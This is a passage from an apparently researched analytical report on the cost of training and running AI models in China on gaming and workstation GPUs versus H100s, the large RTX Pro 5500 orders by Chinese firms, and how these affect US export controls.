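They explained that the RTX 5090 has no widely available public rental market because of NVIDIA's licence terms, and that some private providers had confirmed similar prices. But the rents Huxiu reported that month start at 3.5 yuan ($0.51) an hour. At 3.5 to 5 yuan an hour, the 22,514 card-hours for the best Puro-2B model would cost $11,600 to $16,600 instead of $6,900.

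At those rents, the RTX 5090's advantage over an H200 at $4.00 an hour shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.6 times. It has no clear advantage over an H200 rented in China for 18 yuan an hour. The paper's figure is a fair estimate of what a laboratory saves by owning RTX 5090s for five years, but it does not apply to someone renting them.

### A full comparison: RTX 4090s or H100s

At the 70% MFU that Sun and colleagues measured, 64 RTX 4090s would take about 34 days, or 52,000 card-hours, to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of text.

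An H100 at 50% MFU would be 4.3 times as fast as each of these cards, so the same run would take 12,200 H100-hours, or about 32 days on 16 H100s.

The purchase prices per card are:

- RTX 4090: 14,000 yuan for the card, plus 10,000 yuan for its share of the server and network.
- H100: 200,000 yuan for the card, plus 50,000 yuan for its share of the server and network.

The server and network costs are assumptions. With them, an eight-card H100 server costs 2 million yuan, slightly more than the $281,000 per server in the EarthMade smuggling case. The cluster lasts four years and is busy 75% of the time, so each card works for 26,280 hours. Each card is counted as using twice its rated power, to allow for cooling and the rest of the server. That comes to 0.9 kilowatts for an RTX 4090 and 1.4 for an H100. Electricity is assumed to cost 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

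| Cost of the run | 64 RTX 4090s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cards' price | 28,000 yuan | 93,000 yuan |
| Share of servers and network | 20,000 yuan | 23,000 yuan |
| Electricity | 28,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| Total | 76,000 yuan ($11,000) | 126,000 yuan ($19,000) |

The RTX 4090s are 40% cheaper. The gap in upfront cost is larger, at about 1.5 million yuan for the RTX 4090 cluster and 4 million for the H100s. This matters to a laboratory whose fixed equipment budget may not cover even one H100 server.

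The H100 price is the least reliable figure here, because it dates from the height of demand around early 2024. The two clusters would cost the same if it fell to about 91,000 yuan per card. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff and breakdowns, and 64 rebuilt cards in eight servers probably need more attention than 16 H100s in two.

### What changes the answer

Each row of the next table changes one assumption. The last row replaces all the ownership costs with rents from November and December 2026.

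| | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 76,000 yuan | 126,000 yuan |
| Electricity at 0.3 yuan | 62,000 yuan | 121,000 yuan |
| Electricity at 1.2 yuan | 104,000 yuan | 137,000 yuan |
| RTX 4090 at its June price of 27,000 yuan | 101,000 yuan | 126,000 yuan |
| H100s at an MFU of 70% | 76,000 yuan | 90,000 yuan |
| RTX 4090s at an MFU of 11% | 480,000 yuan | 126,000 yuan |
| Both clusters busy only 20% of the time | 206,000 yuan | 445,000 yuan |
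| Renting | 104,000–208,000 yuan | 201,000 yuan |

The RTX 4090s use nearly three times as much electricity, but its price would have to reach about 2.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to cancel their cost advantage.

MFU matters far more. The RTX 4090s have to reach at least 42% to be worth buying. They reached only 11% in the 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, and at that rate the run would cost almost four times as much as on H100s. A laboratory without engineers who can set up a system like MEPipe could easily lose more money through poor software than it saves on hardware.

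A university that trains models only now and then wastes much less money on a rack of idle RTX 4090s than on idle H100s, because the H100s cost more to buy.

For renters, the break-even price is about 3.9 yuan per RTX 4090-hour. Most of the quoted range is below that, but the quotes are for ordinary card-hours. A customer who needs eight servers with a fast network between them may have to pay more. If the H100s ran at an MFU of 70%, the break-even price would fall to about 2.8 yuan.

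Model size has its greatest effect on a single server, where the cards may not have enough memory. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times for two models on eight RTX 3090s and on eight H100s. CFi's *算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.77 an hour to $2.40 by July 2026. With the lower of those rents and Clore.ai's for the RTX 3090, the costs are:

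| Model | Eight RTX 3090s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $860–1,440 | $1,360 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | $36,000–60,000 | $10,900 |

The RTX 3090s are competitive for the small model and three to six times as expensive for the larger one. MEPipe avoided most of that extra cost by dividing its models among 64 cards.

### Idle data centres in 2025

In early 2025, many owners of gaming cards could not find enough customers. TrendForce's *China's AI Compute Dilemma* (2025) reported that technology firms and local governments had stockpiled NVIDIA chips in response to US export controls, and that many data centres full of advanced GPUs were idle.

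One result was the resale of 48 GB RTX 4090Ds, which Liang and Chen reported in DigiTimes that April. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, an AI data centre had to rent out more than 70% to 75% of its capacity to make a profit, but actual use was below 20%. Renting would take three to five years to recover the cost of the cards. Companies that resold them could make several times the profit and immediately had cash to repay the bank loans they had bought the cards with.

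AutoDL rented out an ordinary RTX 4090 for $0.31, or about 2.3 yuan, an hour. At that rate, a card busy 20% of the time would earn about 4,000 yuan a year before electricity costs. It would take about five years to earn as much as selling the card for 20,000 yuan, and about ten to match a sale at 40,000. At 75% use, those times would fall to about 16 and 32 months. A 48 GB card could probably rent for more, but not enough to make up for being idle most of the time.

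TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* mentions another explanation, that the owners were making room for newer hardware. Both explanations could be true, since an owner with idle cards has a reason to sell them before a new generation lowers their price.

### Did the glut last into 2026?

Demand for AI computing in China grew by 417% in a year and supply by 128%, according to China Academy of Information and Communications Technology figures cited by Huxiu. Customers for high-end training chips generally had to sign contracts of one to three years. Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reported in September that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all raised their cloud computing prices that year, some by more than 30%.

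H100 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their level at the start of the year, then recovered sharply in April and May, according to 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), which draws on a report by the American venture capital firm a16z. By October, H200 rents were 143% higher than in January. Rents for the newer B200 rose 28% between May and November, and those for the H100 and A100 rose less, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

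Some evidence points the other way. Average use of China's AI computing centres was still only about 30% in October. TMTPost's article on card owners also mentions that multi-year rents for NVIDIA hardware fell by nearly 40%, without naming the chips or the source. That fall is hard to reconcile with the rises in H100 and B200 rents. The low average use is easier to explain, because centres with old chips, poor connections or no suitable customers can stand idle while others have waiting lists.

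The shortage barely helped owners of RTX 4090s. Rents for the cards hardly changed between August and December, and the cards lost about half their June value. Developers who cannot find H100s for a large training run apparently do not rent RTX 4090s instead.

### How long does a card take to pay for itself?

Wang Yan, who manages computing at the Sichuan rental company that Huxiu profiled, said that providers set prices to recover their hardware costs in three to five years. His own company aims for four years. Its profit margin on GPU rental is only 5% to 10%, because the price of high-end GPUs has risen faster than rents. Investors who bought high-end hardware cheaply in 2024 and 2025 expected to recover their money in three to five years, but the rise in prices has cut that to about two.

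TMTPost estimates that gaming cards take two to four years to recover their cost if they are always rented out, and more than four if some are not rented. After electricity and hosting, a fully rented RTX 4090 earns 570 to 2,000 yuan a month, and an RTX 5090 earns 1,300 to 2,400. At the RTX 4090 rates, an owner who paid 37,000 yuan in June for a card and its share of a server would need 1.5 to 5.5 years to recover the cost. An owner who paid 24,000 yuan in December would need 1 to 3.5 years.

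The same figures imply that electricity and hosting cost about 900 yuan a month for each RTX 4090, or 1.2 yuan an hour. That is more than twice the electricity cost in the 13-billion-parameter example, so choosing gaming cards saves less if the owner pays someone else to house them.

Small operators have thin margins. The operator of a small data centre in Ningxia, in north-western China, told TMTPost that it takes in about 100,000 yuan a month when full but costs 110,000 to run, including hardware purchases. Small operators usually rent out their cards by the month or quarter, so their income can fall long before they have paid for the cards. Large companies can sign tenants for three to five years.

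### Which jobs suit gaming cards?

Gaming cards are best suited to inference, as long as the model fits in a card's memory. Memory bandwidth matters most when serving a single user, and at December prices an RTX 4090 offers about four times as much bandwidth per yuan as an H100 at 200,000 yuan. At current rents it offers 1.2 to 2.5 times as much. Slow links do not matter because the cards communicate little or not at all during inference. Wang told Huxiu that inference customers are flexible about which card they use, and an agent who finds tenants for small owners told TMTPost that these owners take only image generation and inference for short video dramas.

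Fine-tuning on one server is also cheaper with gaming cards. At 2025 rents of $0.29 for an RTX 4090 and $0.69 for an A800, and at the speeds measured for RoundPipe, fine-tuning on eight RTX 4090s would cost at most 55% as much as on eight A800s running the best existing software. RoundPipe also made A800s up to 47% faster, and with that gain the figure would rise to about 81%.

Gaming cards are suitable for pre-training models of up to a few billion parameters, or up to roughly 13 billion if a team has 64 cards and good software. At 34 billion parameters, RTX 4090s still cost slightly less than A800s on paper, but 64 of them would take more than eight months to train a model, and few developers would wait that long. A larger cluster would finish sooner but be less efficient.

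Above that size, or for any job that needs thousands of chips, no measurements show that gaming cards save money. The savings on purchase price would have to cover the cost of more electricity, more servers, a larger network and more frequent breakdowns. A developer with a deadline has another reason to pay for H100s, because a model trained more cheaply may be out of date by the time it is finished.

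## Why are China's largest firms ordering workstation cards by the million?

Developers on a deadline would rather pay for data-centre accelerators, but US rules keep the newest ones out of China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that NVIDIA designed to stay just below the US limits. By October 2026 the three firms had reportedly ordered more than three million, though they will probably receive far fewer in 2027.

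### What the RTX Pro 5500 is

NVIDIA added the card to its website in September 2026, apparently without a press release. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* that the card has 21,760 CUDA cores (NVIDIA's general-purpose processing units), as many as the RTX 5090. It has 84 GB of error-correcting memory and draws up to 600 watts.

The memory moves 1,398 GB per second, only 2 GB per second below the threshold that Intel described to its Chinese customers. This is further evidence that NVIDIA has to respect the same limit, and the company seems to have tuned the card to fit. The card probably reaches 84 GB with 28 chips of 3 GB each, two on each of 14 memory channels, whereas the RTX 5090 has 16 channels. At the RTX 5090's memory speed, 14 channels would carry 1,568 GB per second, so NVIDIA must also have slowed the memory by about 11%. The card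 maker PNY lists a narrower connection, equal to 13 channels, which Lilly thinks may be a typo. Even 13 channels would exceed the threshold at the RTX 5090's speed.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published the card's total processing performance (TPP), or the Tensor Core speed needed to calculate it. But an export-compliant workstation card must stay below a TPP of 4,800, which means fewer than 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The RTX 5090 has the same number of cores and a TPP of 6,704, so NVIDIA must have made the new card at least 28% slower than the RTX 5090 for AI, much as it did with the RTX 5090D.

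The card's legal status also depends on how NVIDIA describes it. 快科技's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026) reports that NVIDIA designed it for rack-mounted workstations, which sit in a server room while their users work elsewhere, so it is close to a data-centre product. If the card uses the RTX 5090's chip and has a TPP just under 4,800, its performance density is about 6.4, and NVIDIA would need a licence to export it as a data-centre card. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep calling it a workstation card, even when customers order it in very large quantities.

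The table compares the RTX Pro 5500 with an RTX 5090 and an H100. The RTX Pro 5500's price is from Reuters' report on the October orders. The other two are Chinese market prices, from December 2026 for the RTX 5090 and about early 2024 for the H100.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 5500 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
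| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 210 | Under 300 | 989 |
| Price | $4,300 | $11,400 | $28,000 |
| Price per GB of memory | $134 | $136 | $350 |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $20,000 | Over $37,000 | $28,000 |

At that price, the RTX Pro 5500 is expensive for its computing speed but fairly cheap for its memory, so it suits inference better than training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on one RTX Pro 5500 but would need three RTX 5090s. According to 快科技, an owner can also divide the card into two isolated 42 GB halves, which would be useful to a company that rents out computing power.

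### A similar card sold badly in 2025

NVIDIA had already launched a similar workstation-class card for China in mid-2025, the RTX 6000D, which it had slowed down to meet the US limits. 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, relays a Reuters report that the two cards perform similarly. Chinese firms avoided the RTX 6000D because they thought it cost too much for what it could do.

*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firms were also hoping Washington would allow sales of more powerful chips. That hope faded as the restrictions stayed in place and computing power remained scarce. NVIDIA has since stopped making the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China has doubled, according to 권.

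Demand went from weak to overwhelming in about a year, probably because the buyers' alternatives got worse. The two cards are too similar for better hardware to explain the change.

### What Chinese firms can no longer buy or rent

US rules bar NVIDIA from selling its B300 data-centre accelerator in China. US officials review exports of the older H200 case by case and attach conditions to the licences, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). A company that needs hardware by a certain date cannot rely on licences that may never be granted. Jensen Huang has said the restrictions cut NVIDIA's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

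Chinese firms had also been developing models on powerful NVIDIA chips rented in data centres abroad, according to 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. That option has narrowed too, as NVIDIA has reportedly told overseas cloud partners to earn 51% of their revenue outside China.

The US government went further on 16 November 2026, when it released a rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out two main changes for AI chips:

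- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

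BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay before the rule took effect, but Morrison Foerster, writing three days later, said it took effect on 19 November. The law firm is the better source, although some provisions could still have later deadlines.

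The rule seems to have had effects within days. The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026) appeared alongside a report that NVIDIA had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries on the new list. The rule may help explain why orders were so much higher by December, since a card in a Chinese server room does not depend on a data centre owner abroad. It cannot explain the October orders, which came before it.

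Chinese chips are the remaining alternative, and the big firms are buying them too. 정 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will move part of next year's budget for NVIDIA chips and computing services to Chinese-made chips. But Chinese factories lack the capacity and equipment to make enough of them. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company was limiting foreign sales of its AI chips because it could hardly meet demand at home.

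### How many cards have they ordered, and how many will come?

Most of the order figures come from people who spoke anonymously to two news organisations. Two people told Reuters about the October orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which were worth over $35 billion at about $11,400 per card. The higher December total comes from 정's summary of a report in The Information, an American technology publication.

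Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports the November estimate that only 1% of the orders would arrive soon. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) adds that the estimate covers four months and that tens of thousands of cards would arrive by early 2027.

The last column below converts the cards to H100-equivalents by assuming each card performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the most an export-compliant card could reach, so the true numbers are lower.

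| Date of report | Figure | Source | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Over 3 million cards ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Reuters, two people | 910,000 for 3 million |
| 20 October | Over 6 million ordered by all customers in China | Reuters, two people | 1.8 million for 6 million |
| 20 October | 5% to 10% of orders may be filled | Reuters, one person | 90,000–180,000 |
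| 20 October | No more than 3 million made worldwide in 2027 | Reuters, one person | 910,000 |
| November | About 1% of 6 million delivered by early 2027 | Radar Digital | 18,000 |
| 2 December | Over 10 million ordered in China | The Information, via 정 | 3 million for 10 million |
| 2 December | 6 million to be made over the next one to two years | The Information, via 정 | 1.8 million |

The delivery estimates conflict less than they seem to. According to Stan, NVIDIA has told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so a forecast that ends in early 2027 covers little more than the start of production.

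The production figures are harder to reconcile with the warning that customers might get 5% to 10% of what they ordered. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards, while an output of three million would cover half of the October orders if every card went to China. NVIDIA may plan to sell most of the cards elsewhere, or the warning may concern only the first allocations. Three million may also be a maximum that the company does not expect to reach.

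The December plan for six million cards matches Reuters' ceiling if NVIDIA takes two years to make them. If NVIDIA makes them in one year, it has doubled its plans since October. A doubling would be surprising, because two of Reuters' sources expect NVIDIA to use much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin, its next data-centre platform. NVIDIA presumably earns more from a Rubin chip than from a workstation card.

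A reasonable estimate for Chinese deliveries in 2027 is therefore between a few hundred thousand and somewhat under three million cards. Even the low end is about 75 times the 4,000 cards that the best-documented workshop converted in its busiest known month.

### Why the orders overstate demand

A buyer who expects to receive only a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs, so the size of an order partly reflects how much rationing the buyer expects. Total orders rose from over six million to over ten million in about six weeks, after NVIDIA had warned that it could not fill them. The new remote-access rule may explain some of the increase, but buyers would also be expected to inflate their orders after such a warning. If they can cancel for free, a large order costs them almost nothing. The reports do not specify whether they can, or whether they have paid deposits.

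The totals may also count some cards more than once. A company that asks two distributors for the same cards, intending to take whichever arrive first, would appear in both distributors' orders. A reseller's order and its customer's order could also cover the same cards. No direct evidence shows how common this is, but about half of the October total came from buyers other than the three giants, and the deals that smaller firms have announced are tiny by comparison.

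Tansun Technology, one of those buyers, supplies software and services to banks and other financial firms. Its deal is for 20,000 cards, less than 1% of three million. Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that Tansun's shares closed 12% higher on 9 October after the company announced the deal with few details. A small listed company can therefore benefit from announcing a purchase long before any cards arrive. In a stock exchange filing on 13 October, Tansun warned that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or shrink the delivery, according to 권.

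Electricity is another reason for doubt. Ten million cards at 600 watts each would draw up to six gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. China could supply that much, but the buyers would need years to build and connect the data centres.

### Did ByteDance train models on the card?

In October, Reuters' sources said that the buyers wanted the cards mainly for inference. Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, published in The Information on 2 December, cites three people with direct knowledge who said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had recently found they could also train AI models by linking large numbers of desktop chips. According to 정, the companies used RTX Pro 5500s and found in early tests that they could pre-train small models.

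The dates make it doubtful that the companies tested a large cluster of RTX Pro 5500s. NVIDIA was due to send out only early samples in December, and The Information's report came out on December 2. ByteDance is a big enough customer that it may have received some cards early, but it is unlikely to have had enough to link "large numbers" of them when only tens of thousands were expected in all of China by early 2027.

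The hardware used in the tests is unconfirmed, and the companies may have used similar cards instead. Liu's summary refers only to chips made for desktop computers, and the article's keywords include both the RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX PRO 6000. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and was not designed to stay below the export limits, so tests on it would make the RTX Pro 5500 look better than it is. The RTX 6000D would have been a closer substitute, because it performs about as well as the new card and was on sale in China in 2025.

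The result is plausible, because academic teams had already pre-trained a two-billion-parameter model on 96 RTX 5090s and run short tests at up to 34 billion parameters on 64 RTX 4090s. The RTX Pro 5500 should be easier to use than either, because it has much more memory. With ZeRO-2, training a 13-billion-parameter model on eight cards takes about 49 GB per card, not counting activations. That is about twice the memory of an RTX 4090 but leaves 35 GB free on an RTX Pro 5500, so the cards would not have to keep fetching parameters from each other. NVIDIA also allows workstation cards to transfer data directly to each other, which it blocks on gaming cards.

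Slow links between cards would still limit a very large cluster. 정 adds that connecting many desktop cards raises electricity and operating costs. Matching one H100's peak speed would take at least 3.3 RTX Pro 5500s, which together draw almost three times as much power.

Neither Liu's summary nor 정's article gives the size of the models, the number of cards or the length of the runs. A "small" model at a company like ByteDance could have two billion parameters or 30 billion. The tests are evidence that the big firms see these cards as a possible fallback for training, which is consistent with buying them mainly for inference. They do not show that ByteDance has trained any of its products on these cards.

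### Weimob's 5,000 cards

The best-documented purchase is much smaller. On 26 November 2026 Weimob, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells online commerce and marketing software, disclosed that it would buy 5,000 RTX Pro 5500s. 金融界's *微盟集团旗下微盟智算拟向英迈电子、上海赋欣采购合计5000件GPU，总代价约4.305亿元* (2026) describes the stock exchange filing in detail. The article is labelled as AI-generated, but International Business Times' *US Chip Curbs Can't Shake China's Appetite For Nvidia* (2026) reports the same quantities and prices.

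Weimob's computing subsidiary signed two separate agreements:

| Supplier | Cards | Total price | Price per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary of Ingram Micro, a US-listed distributor | 4,000 | 344 million yuan | 86,000 yuan |
| Shanghai Fuxin | 1,000 | 86.5 million yuan | 86,500 yuan |

The price works out at roughly $13,000 per card, which is 11% to 14% more than Reuters reported for the three giants. A small customer would expect to pay more, and China's 13% value-added tax could explain the whole difference if Reuters' figure excludes it.

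Weimob said it used more than one supplier because of market conditions and to make its supply more reliable. It plans to use the cards for inference, mainly to generate images and short marketing videos for merchants. *微盟集团签署GPU采购协议，AI战略向算力基础设施延伸* (程, 2026) also describes the purchase as inference hardware and says Weimob will buy it in batches. The company told investors that its results would depend on chip supply and delivery times, according to The News International.

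Weimob plans to serve its own products first, lease spare capacity to other companies, and resell computing hardware. This puts the software company in the same business as the operators who rent out RTX 4090s. If its cards are busy 75% of the time for four years, Weimob has to earn about 3.3 yuan per card-hour just to recover their purchase price. RTX 5090s rented for 3.5 to 5 yuan an hour in December. Servers and electricity add to Weimob's costs, so it would need to charge more than the cheapest RTX 5090 rentals. It may be able to do so because its cards have over two and a half times as much memory.

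At peak speed, all 5,000 cards would equal at most about 1,500 H100s. If suppliers filled only 5% to 10% of the order in the first year, Weimob would have 250 to 500 cards, equal to at most about 150 H100s.

### How these orders differ from the informal clusters

Buyers of RTX Pro 5500s and buyers of rebuilt RTX 4090s both fill server rooms with cards that NVIDIA sells for desktop computers, and they accept slow links between the cards, largely because better chips are unavailable. The big firms want 84 GB per card, and workshops add memory to gaming cards, so that each card can hold a larger model.

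The supply chain for these cards differs from that of informal clusters, even if the technology is similar. Weimob buys from a subsidiary of an American distributor and announces the price to investors, while a smuggler hides the user's name and a workshop may not know where its chips came from. The cards need no new boards or leaked firmware, and buyers can expect a normal warranty. NVIDIA's licence clause against data-centre use does not apply to the RTX Pro line.

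The Chinese government also appears to accept these purchases, although it reportedly stopped imports of the RTX 5090D V2 in May. A company listed in Shenzhen announced an order for 20,000 cards, which it probably would not have done if it expected customs to block them. Officials could later block the RTX Pro 5500 too, once Chinese chipmakers can meet more of the demand.

If the cards arrive in large numbers, they will compete with gaming cards for inference customers, who are the main source of income for many small rental operators. If only a twentieth of the orders are filled, the firms still waiting will need computing power, which they could get from the RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s already in the country.

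## Do these clusters defeat the purpose of the export controls?

Clusters of rebuilt gaming cards give a Chinese developer very little help in training a frontier model, which is the main thing the United States wants to prevent. They could help with smaller military and surveillance systems, but the controls were never strict enough to stop those. The RTX Pro 5500 is a bigger problem for the policy, because Chinese firms can buy it legally and have ordered millions.

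### What the controls are for

In the introduction to its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to keep China from obtaining technology that would modernise its armed forces. Its stated concerns are weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. In a passage quoted by CSET, the agency was particularly worried about chips that can "train frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". BIS's examples include drones, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks.

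BIS also said it had tried not to "undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade", which helps explain why it treated gaming cards more lightly. According to CSET, BIS wanted to avoid controlling chips that buyers could not easily use in data centres to train large AI systems. Chinese workshops have fitted eight RTX 5090s into one server, which weakens the assumption that gaming cards are hard to use this way, but one server is far smaller than a frontier cluster.

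### Frontier training

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* makes the most detailed case that gaming cards matter. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 and found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions within ten years. That would be enough to repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 training quickly, and within five years to match the computing IAPS expected GPT-5 to need.

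IAPS did not think gaming cards would keep China level with the frontier. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035, so a million gaming cards would match about 330,000 data-centre GPUs in 2025 but only 200,000 newer ones in 2035.

The simulations are also a poor guide to what has happened since. IAPS called its largest scenario implausible because BIS would probably react to imports on that scale. IAPS also assumed that developers typically trained their best models on tens of thousands of chips, but NVIDIA's spokesman now says they usually use 100,000 or more. Puro-2B, the largest documented training run on gaming cards in China, used about 1/23,000 of the computing that 100,000 H100s could do in three months.

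The argument that many weaker chips add up is much stronger for the RTX Pro 5500. IFP, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about the H20 after three Chinese firms ordered 1.3 million of them for over $16 billion. It calculated that the order was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest computing cluster. The RTX Pro 5500 has up to twice the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only about a third of its memory bandwidth. Chinese customers have ordered several times as many of them.

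The estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had computing power equal to roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. If NVIDIA delivers 300,000 RTX Pro 5500s in 2027, they will add at most 5% to that total. If it delivers just under three million, they will add at most 45%.

The buyers want most of these cards for inference, which BIS emphasised less than training. But a firm that runs inference on workstation cards can keep its better accelerators for training, so the two uses are hard to separate. In a letter about the H20, US congressman John Moolenaar called high-bandwidth memory "a critical factor for AI inference workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. The RTX Pro 5500 uses slower graphics memory, so the 2025 bandwidth limit does make it less suited to inference, although this did not deter the buyers.

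### Military use and surveillance

Military systems do not always need a frontier model. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage can be far smaller than a chatbot, and one server of RTX 4090s may be enough to train and run it. Automatic target recognition is one of the uses BIS listed, so in principle gaming cards could undermine this aim much more easily than the first.

There is little evidence that these clusters defeat the purpose of the export controls. C4ADS's clearest example is a request for ten RTX 4090s by Shanghai Maritime University, which once supplied a state-owned defence manufacturer's ship-design institute, but the stated use was civilian. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) adds that most of the universities and institutes it found buying restricted chips have ties to China's government and defence industry. Those ties do not prove military use, but they make it hard to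 rule out for any given server.

Gaming cards can also handle some surveillance work. C4ADS lists a contract for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, which specialises in ethnic minority studies, as part of a "smart classroom" project. It considers the purchase especially worrying because the government has a record of surveilling minorities. C4ADS does not name the server's chips, but a gaming card can easily run facial recognition for a classroom.

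Better enforcement would not solve this problem, because a military laboratory can use an RTX 3090, which the rules do not cover, or an RTX 4090D, which NVIDIA designed to be exempt. The United States would have to keep nearly all fast gaming cards out of China to deny such a laboratory a few dozen capable ones, and the cards already there would still work.

### Larger gaps in the controls

Gaming cards appear to add little computing power compared with smuggled data-centre accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how many shipments went undetected. CNAS (2025) had already argued that smuggling significantly undermined the controls. It noted that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had used Chinese chips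 for training.

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, which rates gaming cards higher than the 16-bit conversion does. Even so, matching Epoch's central estimate would take about two million RTX 4090s. The 4,000 cards that one factory converted in December 2023 are about 0.2% of that number.

But Epoch AI's figures probably miss some gaming cards. Its list of smuggling cases includes only data-centre models. For example, Epoch AI counts the ALX Solutions case as about 1,600 H100s, although prosecutors also accused the company of shipping RTX 4090s.

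Chinese firms also rent powerful chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, a newer accelerator than the H100, through a Japanese cloud company. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, but Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, notes that it does not cover data centres in the United States. She cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of NVIDIA's top Blackwell chips in the United States (range 10,000 to 200,000). Even if each of those chips were only as fast as an H100, ByteDance would need about 360,000 RTX 4090s to replace them.

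Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that closing these larger gaps would double the United States' lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve. This would require the United States to enforce its controls on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing the H200. No plausible crackdown on RTX 4090s could increase the lead by that much.

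### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

When the RTX Pro 5500 orders became public in October, NVIDIA blamed "outdated" curbs, Stan reported. The company has a commercial interest, since by Huang's account the curbs took away nearly all of its Chinese market for data-centre accelerators. It already has more orders for the RTX Pro 5500 than it can fill, so looser rules would help it mainly by letting it sell pricier chips. The rules do look outdated in that BIS rates cards one at a time while customers now order them by the hundred thousand, but that does not help NVIDIA's case.

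Huang also argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner, according to Rhodium Group. The Cipher Brief similarly says the controls gave the United States time but encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips and get better results from less hardware.

One good reply is that Chinese production is still small. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of NVIDIA's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because NVIDIA is growing faster.

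The other reply is that Beijing would support its chipmakers anyway. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that a temporary relaxation changes little, because China knows the United States could cut off its supply at any time. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise see no sign that H200 sales have altered China's plans. IFP reports that Chinese regulators even banned purchases of two chips that Washington allowed, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Price may therefore be only part of the reason the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation-class card, sold badly in 2025.

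Domestic chips could also make the informal clusters unnecessary. IAPS expected Chinese accelerators to be about as fast as the best gaming cards, and thought developers would have little reason to use gaming cards once they could get enough domestic accelerators. It estimated that even a large stockpile of gaming cards would provide at most a fifth of the computing power that Chinese-made chips would.

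Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably true, but controls can still slow a rival's progress.

### Ending the exemption for chips not sold for data centres

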